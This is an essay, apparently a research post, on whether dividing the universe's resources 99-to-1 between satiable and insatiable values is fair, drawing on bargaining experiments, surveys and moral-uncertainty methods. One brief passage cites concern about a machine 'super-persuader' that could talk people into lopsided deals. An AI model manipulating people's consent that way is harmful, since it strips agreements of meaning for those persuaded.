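In the simple models with complete information, rational bargainers always agree. Real ones don't. Roth and Murnighan (1982) gave one player in each pair a $20 prize and the other a $5 prize, and varied who knew both prizes. They also varied whether the players knew what information the other had. Agreements that equalised expected winnings became common only when the $5 player knew both prizes. Stanford University's *Nash Bargaining*, a set of lecture slides, lists how often the pairs failed to agree and so won nothing:

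| Who knew both prizes | Failures when players knew who had been told | Failures when they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Neither player | 14% | 8% |
| Only the $20 player | 20% | 17% |
| Only the $5 player | 19% | 33% |
| Both players | 17% | 26% |

In the worst case, a third of the talks failed. Roth suggests this is because the $5 player asks for more tickets to make up for their small prize, but the $20 player can't check that the prize is small and honestly doubts it. The $5 player can't tell whether the doubt is honest or a tactic. When $5 players knew both prizes, they got better terms but agreed less often, so their average winnings hardly changed.

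A satiable party that says it needs a certain share is in much the same position when its opponent is sceptical. If a third of such talks collapsed and left both sides with nothing, its expected satisfaction could not exceed 67%, even if every successful deal satisfied it fully. Unlike the $5 player, it can reduce this risk by asking for very little, because a linear party has less reason to dispute a claimed need for 1% than for 40%.

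Past experience also influenced the bargains. In Roth and Schoumaker's experiment, players with prizes of $10 or $40 each played 25 games. Two groups played the first 15 against computers without knowing it. In one group, the programs conceded or held out so that $10 players got used to receiving about 80% of the tickets and $40 players about 20%. In the other, players got used to equal shares. A third group played against people throughout. In the last ten games, everyone played against people from their own group and could see how each opponent had recently fared. The different expectations proved self-sustaining, and players with different expectations got different payoffs in otherwise identical games.

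None of the standard curves can represent this, because the players' prizes and options were the same in every group. If the first few divisions of the solar system gave satiable parties very small shares, later negotiators might treat small shares as normal even for parties with large needs.

### Risk aversion in the laboratory

In *Risk Aversion in Bargaining*, Murnigham, Roth and Schoumaker (1985, final version 1988) report three experiments that directly test the theorem that a more risk-averse bargainer gets less. They first measured each participant's attitude to risk through choices such as $5 for certain or a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. They then had the more risk-averse participants bargain with the less risk-averse ones over lottery tickets for a large prize. A player who reached a deal but lost the lottery got a small prize, and players who failed to agree got a third sum.

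The models predict that risk aversion weakens a bargainer when the third sum is lower than the small prize, and helps when the third sum is higher, so that a deal can turn out worse than no deal. Each pair played both versions, so the other differences between the two players stayed the same.

The results went in the predicted direction, but Murnighan and colleagues describe the support as modest. At these stakes, the pull of equal shares or equal winnings mattered more than attitudes to risk. That pull could be strong, as in the 1979 experiment, where telling both players what both prizes were changed the average gap in the third game by 37 points.

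Even a large effect would not have shown that satiable values lose in bargaining, because aversion to a gamble over $16 has little to do with satiation. The economist Matthew Rabin demonstrated this in 2000 with a short calculation. Suppose someone turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, and would do so at any level of wealth. If a bend in their value curve is the whole reason, then:

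1. The next $110 must be worth no more to them than the last $100 they already have.
2. Because the curve never bends upwards, each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 as much as the $110 before it.
3. The sum 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … equals 11.
4. So an infinite amount of money is worth at most eleven times as much to them as the next $110.

This person would be satiable and have nearly reached the ceiling after a few thousand dollars. Plenty of people refuse such bets, but hardly anyone is like that, so their caution must mostly come from something else, such as a dislike of losses. The bargaining experiments may therefore have measured the effect of caution rather than satiation.

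Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014), in *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, studied a division closer to the one a satiable party would want. One player negotiates a fixed payment, and the other receives whatever is left of a sum whose size depends on chance. The players who bore this risk were able to bargain for compensation. A party that wants one guaranteed galaxy resembles the player with the fixed payment, and a linear party resembles the player with the remainder. If the laboratory result carried over, the linear party would demand extra for accepting the uncertainty about how many galaxies are reachable. The satiable party could easily meet that demand if its claim were larger than its need, but it would have nothing to spare if the two were equal.

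### Players who need a minimum

Some experiments directly assign players a need. In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) had groups of three divide 24 points. Players who received at least a set minimum could earn more in a second stage by doing sums, counting letters or answering quiz questions. Those who fell short kept their points but could earn nothing more. Points above the minimum were still worth having, so these players resembled people with a strong satiable want and a weaker linear one.

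The central player could negotiate with either of the others, who could not negotiate with each other. An agreement between two players bound all three. Standard models of such networks predict that if everyone were selfish, the central player would take at least five sixths of the points and the player outside the deal would get none. Everyone knew all the minimums. Each row below describes 32 groups, except the fourth, which describes 64.

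| Minimum of the central player | Minimums of the other two | Total needed, out of 24 | Groups in which everyone got their minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 and 1 | 7 | 78% |
| 5 | 5 and 1 | 11 | 69% |
| 5 | 5 and 5 | 15 | 44% |
| 5 | 1 and 12 | 18 | 30% |
| 5 | 9 and 5 | 19 | 59% |
| 5 | 9 and 9 | 23 | 28% |

People were far more generous than the selfish prediction implied. Groups whose members scored higher on a separate test of concern for others were more likely to meet everyone's needs. Yet in the first row, where 17 of the 24 points were spare and an outer player needed only one, 22% of groups still left somebody short. A small need is therefore likely, but not certain, to be met, and someone without a vote depends on the goodwill of people who may prefer to keep the last 4% for themselves.

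Larger needs had a limited effect. When one outer player needed 1 point and the other needed 12, they received about 6 and 7.7 points on average. Need satisfaction also dropped sharply once a need exceeded 8 points, an equal third of the total. Kittel and colleagues explain this by a conflict between two norms, meeting needs and dividing equally, since meeting a need of 9 means giving someone more than an equal share. Both norms would support a party that needs only one galaxy. Both would also support the monument builder who needs 40% in a group of two, but in a larger group 40% is more than an equal share.

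In those games everyone could see everyone's needs, which is rarely possible outside a laboratory. Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2024), in *More Satisfaction, Less Equality*, compared public needs with private ones in the same kind of network. When needs were public, more groups met every player's needs, and players with large needs or weak positions benefited most. But players with small needs tended to receive fewer points than when needs were private, because the two players who made the deal gave them exactly their minimum. Groups with private needs relied more on equal division.

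This is a small-scale example of the difference between a party's share and its satisfaction. A party that is open about needing little protects its satisfaction but gets a smaller share. That is a good trade if it has no use for the surplus, but a party with a weak linear desire for more has a reason not to reveal how little it needs.

*Bargaining According to the Baron-Ferejohn Model, Taking into Account Need* (Springhorn, 2021) reaches a similar result without assuming any goodwill. In its model, three players decide on a division by majority vote, chance picks who makes each proposal, and everyone gets nothing if two rounds fail. Without needs, the proposer keeps two thirds, offers one third to one of the others and leaves the last with nothing. Springhorn then supposes that players die if they receive less than they need. A player who needs less than a rival can accept an offer too small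 for the rival to survive on, and so can always undercut the rival to get into the deal. If there is a deal, a player who needs less than both of the others is part of it and survives, but may get much less than a third. This protection depends on having a vote to trade, so it doesn't extend to someone who needs just as little but cannot vote.

People also judge other people's needs in a way that none of the simple curves describes. Weiss, Bauer and Traub (2017), in *Needs as reference points*, asked participants to imagine that only the state could provide someone with housing, and to rate how just different living conditions were. Ratings rose as conditions improved, but less once the person had the minimum for a decent life, which resembles satiation. Below the minimum, however, the first improvements raised ratings only a little, while those closest to the minimum raised them a great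 deal.

Under hard satiation, half of what a party needs is worth half as much as full satisfaction. For Weiss and colleagues' participants, it would be worth less than half. If an arbiter who thought like them had only enough galaxies to meet half of all needs, satisfying some parties completely would produce a higher total value by their ratings than giving every party half, but it would be terrible for the parties left out.

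### How bargaining changes judgements of a fair split

Players in these experiments had money at stake, which may have affected what they thought was fair. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked outsiders which split was morally best. In one study, two parties negotiated over a fixed amount and one could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. In a second, the parties could trade with someone else instead. In both studies, the outsiders overwhelmingly favoured giving more to the party in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted their judgements precisely. When the same kind of division took the form of a donation, the outsiders instead favoured equality or the worse-off party.

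The same people may therefore approve of a 99-to-1 division of the universe or condemn it, depending on whether they see it as a negotiation or a gift. Unclaimed galaxies may seem like a gift because nobody made them, but rivals who must agree before using them are negotiating. Support for a lopsided settlement might depend heavily on how its advocates describe it, and could weaken among later generations who took no part in the bargaining.

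### How much money people want

In *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, Bain and Bongiorno (2022) asked 7,860 people in 42 community samples across six continents how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal" lives. Respondents chose among hypothetical lottery prizes, each ten times the one before, up to $100 billion. Bain and Bongiorno treated choosing the top prize as a sign of unlimited wants, and only a minority chose it.

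According to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire*, most people in 86% of the countries were content with $10 million or less, and in some countries the typical ideal was as low as $1 million. These sums had to last a lifetime. Quartz's *How much money would you need to live your ideal life* calculates that $1 million would give a 38-year-old who expects to live to 78 $25,000 a year.

Culture made some difference, but individualism and attitudes to inequality don't explain the pattern well. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* describes the United Kingdom as individualistic and concerned about equality, and reports that relatively few people there had unlimited wants. China also had relatively few, although its culture is collectivist and more accepting of inequality.

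The survey let people choose a larger prize without giving anything up, so someone whose private wants stop at $10 million but who has any further use for money, such as curing diseases or feeding strangers, should take the $100 billion and give most of it away. People who chose less either didn't think of such uses or saw great wealth as a burden. The question was about an ideal life, which invites people to think about houses and holidays rather than what they would want for the world. The survey is therefore decent evidence that most people's private wants are satiable, but it provides almost no evidence about their moral ideals.

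The answers are also tiny on a cosmic scale. Giving $10 million to each of 8 billion people would take about 200 times the world's present wealth, and giving them $100 billion each would take two million times as much as the world has now. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so if wealth could grow in proportion to energy, one star could supply even the $100 billion each. Someone who picks the top prize may therefore be satiated by far less than one galaxy. The survey can separate people who want a comfortable life from people who want to be the richest person alive, but it has no option that only someone with an insatiable value would choose.

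Even if a survey found that 90% of people are satiable, 99.99% of resources could still go to insatiable values. Suppose nine people in ten want $10 million each and the tenth always wants more. As the world grows richer, the nine reach their limit and the tenth accounts for all the remaining demand. The division therefore depends on whether an insatiable minority exists, and by Bain and Bongiorno's measure it does.

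Economists could reply that wants grow with income, so people who would settle for $10 million today would want more once they had it. *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, a follow-up paper by Bain and Bongiorno, re-examines American surveys of 11,865 people, collected over 16 years, that earlier work had used to support this view. It argues that the earlier work relied on highly selective parts of the data. Their blog post for CUSP, *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, concludes that even the best evidence for insatiable wants doesn't hold up. That removes an argument for insatiability but doesn't show that wants have a limit, because people who have moved from an average income to a good one are still far from the wealth at which a faint desire for more would dominate.

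### Income and happiness

Researchers have also looked for satiation by comparing how people at different incomes feel. In 2018 Andrew Jebb and three colleagues analysed Gallup World Poll answers from 1.7 million people in 164 countries. They found that people's evaluations of their lives stopped rising at an income of about $95,000 a year for a single person, and that their day-to-day emotions stopped improving at $60,000 to $75,000. The satiation point for life evaluations ranged from about $35,000 in Latin America to about $125,000 in Australia and New Zealand. If it depends on what one's neighbours earn, it could keep rising as everyone gets richer.

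Other data show no such plateau for most people. Daniel Kahneman had reported in 2010 that emotional wellbeing levelled off at an income of about $75,000, while Matthew Killingsworth had found in 2021 that it kept rising. To settle the dispute, they and Barbara Mellers published a joint reanalysis in 2023 of data from 33,391 employed American adults who had reported their feelings at random moments through a phone app. Among the least happy fifth or so, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then flattened. For most people it rose steadily with the logarithm of income, and for the happiest 30% it rose faster above $100,000.

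They traced the earlier plateau largely to the questions, which could detect degrees of unhappiness but not differences among people who were already happy. Any search for satiation could run into the same problem, because a scale with a highest answer produces a flat stretch near the top whether or not the thing it measures levels off.

In 2024 Killingsworth extended the comparison to people worth millions or billions of dollars and found them substantially happier than people who earned over $500,000 a year. All of these studies compare different people. Happy people may earn more, and people who care a lot about money may both pursue and enjoy it, so we can't tell from these figures how much happier a given person would become with more money.

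A value that rises with the logarithm of income is insatiable, but happiness rises only slightly with each doubling of income. In the 2023 analysis, typical happiness differed by about 5 points out of 100 between household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, which are about four doublings apart. At that rate, even someone who started at zero would reach the top of the scale after about 80 doublings.

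A galaxy's resources lie beyond that point. An American uses about 10 kilowatts of power and the Milky Way's stars emit roughly 10^37 watts, a difference of about 110 doublings. Adding the other 20 billion galaxies would take only 34 more. If the logarithmic line somehow continued on an unlimited scale, a person would never be satiated, but owning one galaxy would still give them about 76% of the gain available from owning everything.

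### Why two thousand birds are worth as much as two hundred thousand

Surveys about moral causes seem at first to provide much stronger evidence of satiation. In the best-known survey, from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Psychologists call this weak response to quantity "scope insensitivity".

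Taken literally, the answers imply an extremely flat curve. A hundredfold increase in birds raised the payment by a tenth, so value would be proportional to the number of birds raised to the power 0.02. A party with that curve, bargaining with a linear party under the Nash solution, would get 2% of the stock and be about 92% satisfied.

There are several reasons not to take the answers literally. Each person saw only one number, and people tend to respond more to numbers when they see several side by side. Kahneman and his co-authors suggested that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil on its feathers, whether the number is 2,000 or 200,000, and put a price on the feeling this arouses. If the answers expressed a satiable value, people would have to be indifferent to the deaths of another 198,000 birds once the first 2,000 were safe, and few would accept that description of themselves.

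A limited budget can also stop people's answers from rising with the number of birds saved. Someone who can spare $80 for wildlife might offer all of it for 2,000 birds and have nothing to add for 200,000, even if each bird matters equally to them. Their answer then reflects what they can afford rather than how much they value the extra birds. A division of galaxies would be different because a party with a huge surplus would not have to choose between protecting birds and paying rent.

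The opposite answer has the same weakness, since a respondent who agrees that 200,000 birds matter a hundred times as much as 2,000 may be doing arithmetic rather than reporting a linear value. A question about risk would be harder to answer by reflex. Respondents could be asked to choose between saving 2,000 birds for certain and a 10% chance of saving 200,000. A linear value would favour the gamble, while a value satiated at 2,000 birds would favour the certain option. But ordinary caution also favours the certain option, so the question would need to be asked with many different numbers and odds.

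### Small stakes and present wants

Experiments with payoffs of a few dollars may not show how people treat larger sums of money, let alone cosmic resources. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury offered people choices between safer and riskier lotteries, then multiplied all the payoffs by 20, 50 or 90. Participants became sharply more risk-averse as the stakes rose when the money was real, but raising the stakes made little difference when it was imaginary. The teaching site EconPort describes a similar pattern in an experiment where people named the lowest price at which they would sell a lottery ticket. As the prizes grew, people shifted from being risk-seeking or risk-neutral to being risk-averse.

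Gradual satiation would make people more cautious as stakes rise, as they were in Holt and Laury's lotteries, although the largest prize there was under $350. Risk aversion had a weak effect in the bargaining experiments, but that effect could therefore become strong when more is at stake. Since the change in caution did not appear when the lottery stakes were imaginary, survey questions about imaginary fortunes or birds may miss it too. We can't tell from these data whether the trend continues from hundreds of dollars to billions, let alone to galaxies.

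Laboratory bargaining also has little effect on the rest of a player's life. A student might lose a $5 prize if talks fail, but a satiable party that loses its only galaxy loses everything it cares about. That might make it concede sooner than a student would, or refuse to bargain over the galaxy at all.

The wants that surveys measure may also change over time. People who name $10 million as their ideal are guessing, usually after a few minutes' thought, how they would feel with far more money than they have ever had. Their weak wants may grow stronger as their strong ones are met. Even without great wealth, wants can shift within a generation. CUSP reports that the proportion of Americans who wanted wealth rose between the 1970s and the 1990s. Bain and Bongiorno connect this with cuts to public services, which left people more dependent on their own money. If they are right, how much people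 want depends partly on how safe they feel with what they have, so a settlement that made small holdings secure could make more people content with them.

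## Whether an unequal division is a biased one

Suppose a satiable party and a linear party have equal claims to the universe, and the satiable party receives 1% of it. If its values had also been linear, it would have received half, so its satiable values caused it to lose 49% of the universe. It doesn't follow that anyone treated it unfairly, because it may have had no use for that 49%.

### Four standards

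Fairness could depend on the parties' shares, their satisfaction, whether either would have done better under an equal split, or how much good the division does according to the correct moral view. The table applies each standard to a 99-to-1 division in which the satiable party's satiation point s is 1%.

| Standard | Hard satiation | Gradual satiation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Biased against the satiable party, which has 1% instead of 50% | The same |
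| Equal satisfaction | Very slightly biased against the linear party, at 99% to the other's 100% | Biased against the satiable party, at 63% to the other's 99% |
| No complaint compared with an equal split | Not biased: the satiable party stays at 100% and the linear party rises from 50% to 99% | Biased against the satiable party, which falls from almost 100% to 63% |
| Most good on the correct moral view | 100% of the possible good if the satiable view is correct, 99% if the linear view is | 63% if the satiable view is correct, 99% if the linear view is |

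A party with gradual satiation therefore has a real grievance at 1%, though a share of 4.6% would remove almost all of it.

Equal division is the weakest standard, because it counts stars without regard to what anyone wants them for. *Stratified Utopia* concedes that taking nearly all the stars "isn't nice", but argues that theories equating value with something easy to measure, such as gold, land or labour, have a poor record, and that a "stellar theory of value" would probably do no better.

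Comparison with an equal split is more convincing, since it compares each party only with itself. It also doesn't depend much on how one counts the parties. If nine people in ten are satiable, an equal split by headcount would give them 90%, but under hard satiation they lose nothing by getting 1% instead, as long as that covers all their needs. However, the comparison doesn't determine who should benefit from the move away from equality. Here the linear party gains 49 points of satisfaction and the satiable party gains none, so the satiable party could reasonably ask for something in return, such as stronger protection or a say in how the linear party uses its galaxies.

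By the last standard, a division is biased if it favours the wrong values, however well it treats the people who hold them. If the linear view is correct, only the 1% that went to the satiable party is wasted, but if some third view is correct, both parties may waste their entire shares.

### The case for the division

*Stratified Utopia* calls the 99-to-1 split fair because neither side makes an unreasonable sacrifice. Its author reports that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties would feel nothing on learning that the universe was ten times larger or a tenth the size. They add that this introspection may be unreliable, since people think about parties concretely and about the universe abstractly.

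The essay also proposes a "Nothing-To-Mourn Principle", which says that the best future should leave nobody who imagines it mourning the loss of something. It appeals to people who love particular places and ways of life, but a total utilitarian might still mourn the happy lives that another 200 million galaxies could have held. The principle favours attachments to things that already exist, so someone who thinks lives that are never created matter just as much has little reason to accept it.

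Bostrom and colleagues argue from abundance, using the example of a planner who cares mostly about what consumers want and a little about animals. While the economy is small, the planner allows factory farming because it makes meat cheap. Once the economy is large enough, any concern for animals, however slight, leads the planner to discourage factory farming. The authors use the example to support "epsilon-magnanimity", a small guaranteed floor of generosity. Such a floor could exist because many people with different values each keep some influence, or because at least one extremely powerful actor is slightly generous.

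The example works because consumers have diminishing returns. If their welfare rises with the logarithm of output, a ban that costs a fixed sum hurts them only a hundredth as much after output has grown a hundredfold. A party whose values are linear in resources loses just as much by giving up a galaxy however rich it becomes, so it will give one away only if it values the recipient's aim at least as much as what it could do with that galaxy itself. Abundance helps satiable values only if the people in charge have diminishing returns themselves or measure generosity as a fraction of what they own.

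Bostrom and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't rely on generosity. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of artificial intelligence would share the risk from creating a superintelligent machine, so fairness requires that she receive a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well. This argument gives people with modest wants a claim to compensation, but it leaves open whether to measure the benefit in resources or satisfaction.

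Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill reach a similar conclusion from moral uncertainty. In Forethought's essay on compromise, they say that society should aim to give easily satiated views a small fraction of all resources, because that would be enough to bring many of those views close to their best possible future. If value runs from 0 to 1 on both the satiable and the linear view, and the satiable view needs 1% of resources, giving it that share is worthwhile for anyone who thinks it has more than about a 1% chance of being correct. For a view that needs one galaxy in 20 billion, a chance of one in 20 billion is enough.

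### Power and contentment

Stars are also a source of power. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. On that view, a party with 1% of the stars has a complaint against a neighbour with 99%, even if the neighbour never interferes with it.

A less demanding objection rests only on the risk of loss. Suppose the satiable party has a 10% chance of eventually losing its 1% of the universe, but would have had only a 1% chance of losing what it needs if it had kept half. Its expected satisfaction is then 90% instead of 99%, so it would have done better with an equal split even under hard satiation. The strength of this objection depends mainly on how many fewer resources defence requires than attack.

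The larger party may be able to take the smaller party's share without force, by voting it away. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that if machine minds had votes and vastly outnumbered humans, ordinary democratic principles would entitle them to control welfare payments and the system of property rights. Bostrom and colleagues also worry about a "super-persuader", a machine that could talk almost anyone into almost any deal. An agreement to take 1% would then be poor evidence that the terms were fair. They suggest that consent might count only if the person had a qualified AI adviser.

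Contentment can also be poor evidence that a division is fair. In Forethought's essay on how narrow a target the best futures are, Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people might engineer themselves and their children to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes minds whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, or that somebody press a particular red button at least once. If satisfaction alone made a division fair, whoever controlled the universe could make any division fair by replacing the other party with minds like these.

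*Stratified Utopia* has a version of this problem, since it proposes "firewalls" that would stop people near Earth from learning about the distant regions. The firewalls are meant to keep ordinary concerns meaningful and to prevent anyone from changing these people's values through trades or arguments. The author concedes that they would have worse lives by most measures of welfare, and that this seems unjust. As a remedy, they could move to the outer regions when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. But people who don't know what they have given up can't have accepted the division. A fairer test would be whether they still wanted so little after learning what else they could have.

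Modest wants aren't always a form of resignation, though. Most people in Bain and Bongiorno's survey turned down a hypothetical $100 billion even though nothing prevented them from choosing it.

### Objections to how others use their share

If a party needs 1% of the universe for its own projects, its satisfaction may also depend on what happens in the other 99%. Suppose it objects to suffering anywhere, and its satisfaction falls by one point for every 0.001% of the universe that contains mostly misery. Suppose also that the linear party runs 0.05% of its galaxies on the labour of miserable workers.

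When the linear party has 99% of the universe, it fills about 0.05% of the whole universe with misery, which reduces the satiable party's satisfaction to about 50%. Under an equal split, the linear party would have half as many galaxies and half as many miserable ones, and the satiable party would be 75% satisfied. The satiable party therefore has a 25-point complaint against the unequal division, even though that division gives it every star it needs.

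Giving the satiable party more stars would be an inefficient remedy. Suppose a binding ban on such labour would reduce the linear party's output by 2%. With the 99-to-1 division and the ban, the satiable party is 100% satisfied and the linear party is 97% satisfied. Both do far better than under an equal split without a ban.

If the linear party instead used 5% of its galaxies in this way, the satiable party's satisfaction would fall to almost 50 times its maximum below zero. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) defends this lack of a floor with a thought experiment. The solar system is about to become a hell of excruciating suffering. A new technology might bring civilisation to a painless end first, but if it fails, the hell will be ten times as large. Forethought finds it fairly plausible that a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad. The gamble is then worthwhile only if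 the technology has more than a 90% chance of working. (The paper puts the threshold at 10%, apparently because it swapped the two probabilities.)

If a view limits how much value good things can add but not how much bad things can subtract, and the limit is low, no share of resources may be enough to satisfy it. If one star system of happy people comes close to the limit, and all 10^22 reachable systems could become hells, the worst outcome is about 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. Forethought calculates that someone with this view should prefer human extinction if the chance of the worst outcome is more than about one in 10^22. They could accept a 99-to-1 division only if they were almost perfectly sure how their neighbours would behave.

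Some objections deserve more weight than others. An objection to suffering concerns victims who have a complaint of their own, while someone who merely finds distant hedonium ugly is asking for control over other people's galaxies. If mere dislike counted, the linear party could equally complain about how the satiable party used its 1%. But this distinction doesn't settle every case. For example, someone might think nature has value even if no one is there to see it.

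### Whether those who can do more should get more

An opposite worry is that the satiable party's 1% is too much. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined "utility monsters" who gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. Utilitarianism seems to require everyone else to give up everything for them, which Nozick thought unacceptable. Derek Parfit replied that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worthwhile as the best human life. But he noted that a large enough population has the same effect and is not hard to imagine.

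Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes several ways machines could become "super-beneficiaries", their preferred term for beings that are superhumanly efficient at turning resources into wellbeing. Digital minds might copy themselves in moments, live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, or feel pleasures as intense as the worst torture is painful. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 months of life instead of one.

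This argument also applies to people who reject utilitarianism. Suppose a government pays everyone, including digital minds, a basic income. If the digital minds multiply quickly, an equal payment soon falls below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead tries to give everyone an equal benefit, most of the money goes to the minds that are cheapest to run.

However, the argument applies to fewer linear values than it might seem to. Someone who collects galaxies always wants another, but may get very little wellbeing from it. A mind that wants only a red button pressed is fully satisfied with almost no resources. Insatiability and efficiency are separate traits, so a linear party has no claim to more resources merely because it would always use them.

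A utilitarian cares about how much value the next unit of resources adds. If both parties' values run from 0 to 1, each unit of the first 1% adds a hundred times as much for the satiable party as for the linear one. The satiable party is therefore the utility monster until it has what it needs. The linear party should get that 1% as well only if its 0-to-1 scale counts for more than a hundred times as much as the satiable party's. A total utilitarian might well think it does, because a galaxy of super-beneficiaries could contain so much more welfare than a galaxy of humans.

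Shulman and Bostrom discuss several replies:

- Many moral theories forbid taking people's property to benefit others, and regard giving away one's own as optional. This protects what people already own, but not a claim to galaxies that nobody owns.
- On some views, morality is about making people happy and not about making happy people, so nobody has a duty to create super-beneficiaries. But a strict version also implies that nobody has a reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Once super-beneficiaries exist, the reply no longer works.
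- Humans might be entitled to favour their own communities, as states favour their own citizens. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar arguments to justify the oppression of other groups. Digital minds might also belong to those communities, as colleagues or assistants.
- Contract theories could give each party weight according to its bargaining power. That would keep super-beneficiaries from taking everything unless they were strong enough, but it comes close to "might makes right".

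They favour a compromise that leaves humans a tiny share, and compare it to the common view that societies may protect minorities who are expensive to support, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British royal family.

### How moral uncertainty weighs the two views

Much of this dispute is about scale. Multiplying all of a party's utilities by a hundred changes none of its choices, so no one can tell from its choices whether its satisfaction should count a hundred times as much as someone else's. People who are unsure which moral theory is correct have the same problem. A leading proposal is that they should multiply an option's value under each theory by their confidence in that theory, add up the results, and choose the option with the highest total. This requires putting the theories on a common scale.

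In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) look for a scale that gives theories "equal say", so that theories in which someone has equal confidence have equal influence. Range normalisation gives every theory the same difference in value between its best and worst options. They tentatively prefer variance normalisation, which gives every theory the same variance (the average squared difference between the options' values and their mean). This method requires a judgement of how likely each option was to arise.

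Let p be someone's confidence in a satiable view with hard satiation, and 1 − p their confidence in a linear one. Let k be the weight of the satiable view's whole scale relative to the linear view's. Up to s, each unit of resources adds pk/s if it goes to the satiable view and 1 − p if it goes to the linear view. The satiable view therefore gets its full share when

p > s/(s + k).

The table gives the results for s = 1%. Under the standard value method, which Forethought also lists, the views agree on the difference in value between two particular outcomes.

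| Method | Assumption | Weight k | Confidence the satiable view needs to get its 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The options run from nothing to everything | 1 | 1% |
| Variance | Every division of the universe is equally likely | 5 | 0.2% |
| Variance | 50% chance of extinction, 49% of a small utopia, 1% of a vast future that suits both views | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Standard value | The views agree on the worth of the first star | 0.01 | 50% |

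Variance normalisation can favour either view. If every division is equally likely, 99% of divisions fully satisfy the satiable view, so its variance is small and the method stretches its scale. In the row with extinction, 99% of futures are nearly worthless on the linear view, so the method stretches that view's scale instead. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect variance normalisation to put more at stake for unbounded views, as it does in that row.

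The standard value method removes the advantage of small needs. For a view that needs one galaxy, range normalisation lowers the required confidence to one in 20 billion, but the standard value method keeps it at 50%, because the view's total weight shrinks along with its needs. The argument for satisfying satiable views as a hedge that takes few resources therefore depends on the scale used to compare views, and Moorhouse and MacAskill reject setting that scale by the best and worst possible futures.

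In Forethought's example, a cautious plan has a 90% chance of a modest utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. An ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If all views agree on the gap between extinction and the best future, the cautious plan is much better. Under variance normalisation, it is only slightly better. Comparing the views in pairs instead, and matching them wherever they seem to agree, makes the ambitious plan far better.

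If one view's scale can grow without limit, a theory in which someone has little confidence can determine everything they do. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) define this danger mathematically in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, and propose choosing the option with the highest median, or the highest average after trimming the extremes. With only two views, though, a median weighted by confidence follows the one with more than half the confidence. *Stratified Utopia* makes the same objection to following one's favourite theory, since 51% confidence in linear values would give those values every star.

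Normalisation also offers a reply to Nozick's utility monster. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord note that one might scale down the monster's preferences for the sake of fairness, even if they really are stronger. Shulman and Bostrom object that giving everyone an equal say could give a digital thermostat as much weight as a complex mind. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, shows that variance normalisation can recommend to a person a series of choices that is worse than the opposite choices according to every theory that person finds at all credible.

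The result can even depend on whether people decide about all the galaxies together or one at a time. Suppose they allocate galaxies one at a time and range-normalise the views separately for each choice. When they reach the one galaxy that would satisfy the satiable view, each view's scale runs from losing that galaxy to getting it, so both views have equal stakes. They then allocate the galaxy to the linear view if they are 51% confident in it. If they had decided about all 20 billion galaxies together, the satiable view would have kept its one galaxy even at 99.9% confidence in the linear view. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend using one scale for all decisions, partly because rescaling for each choice can make a person prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.
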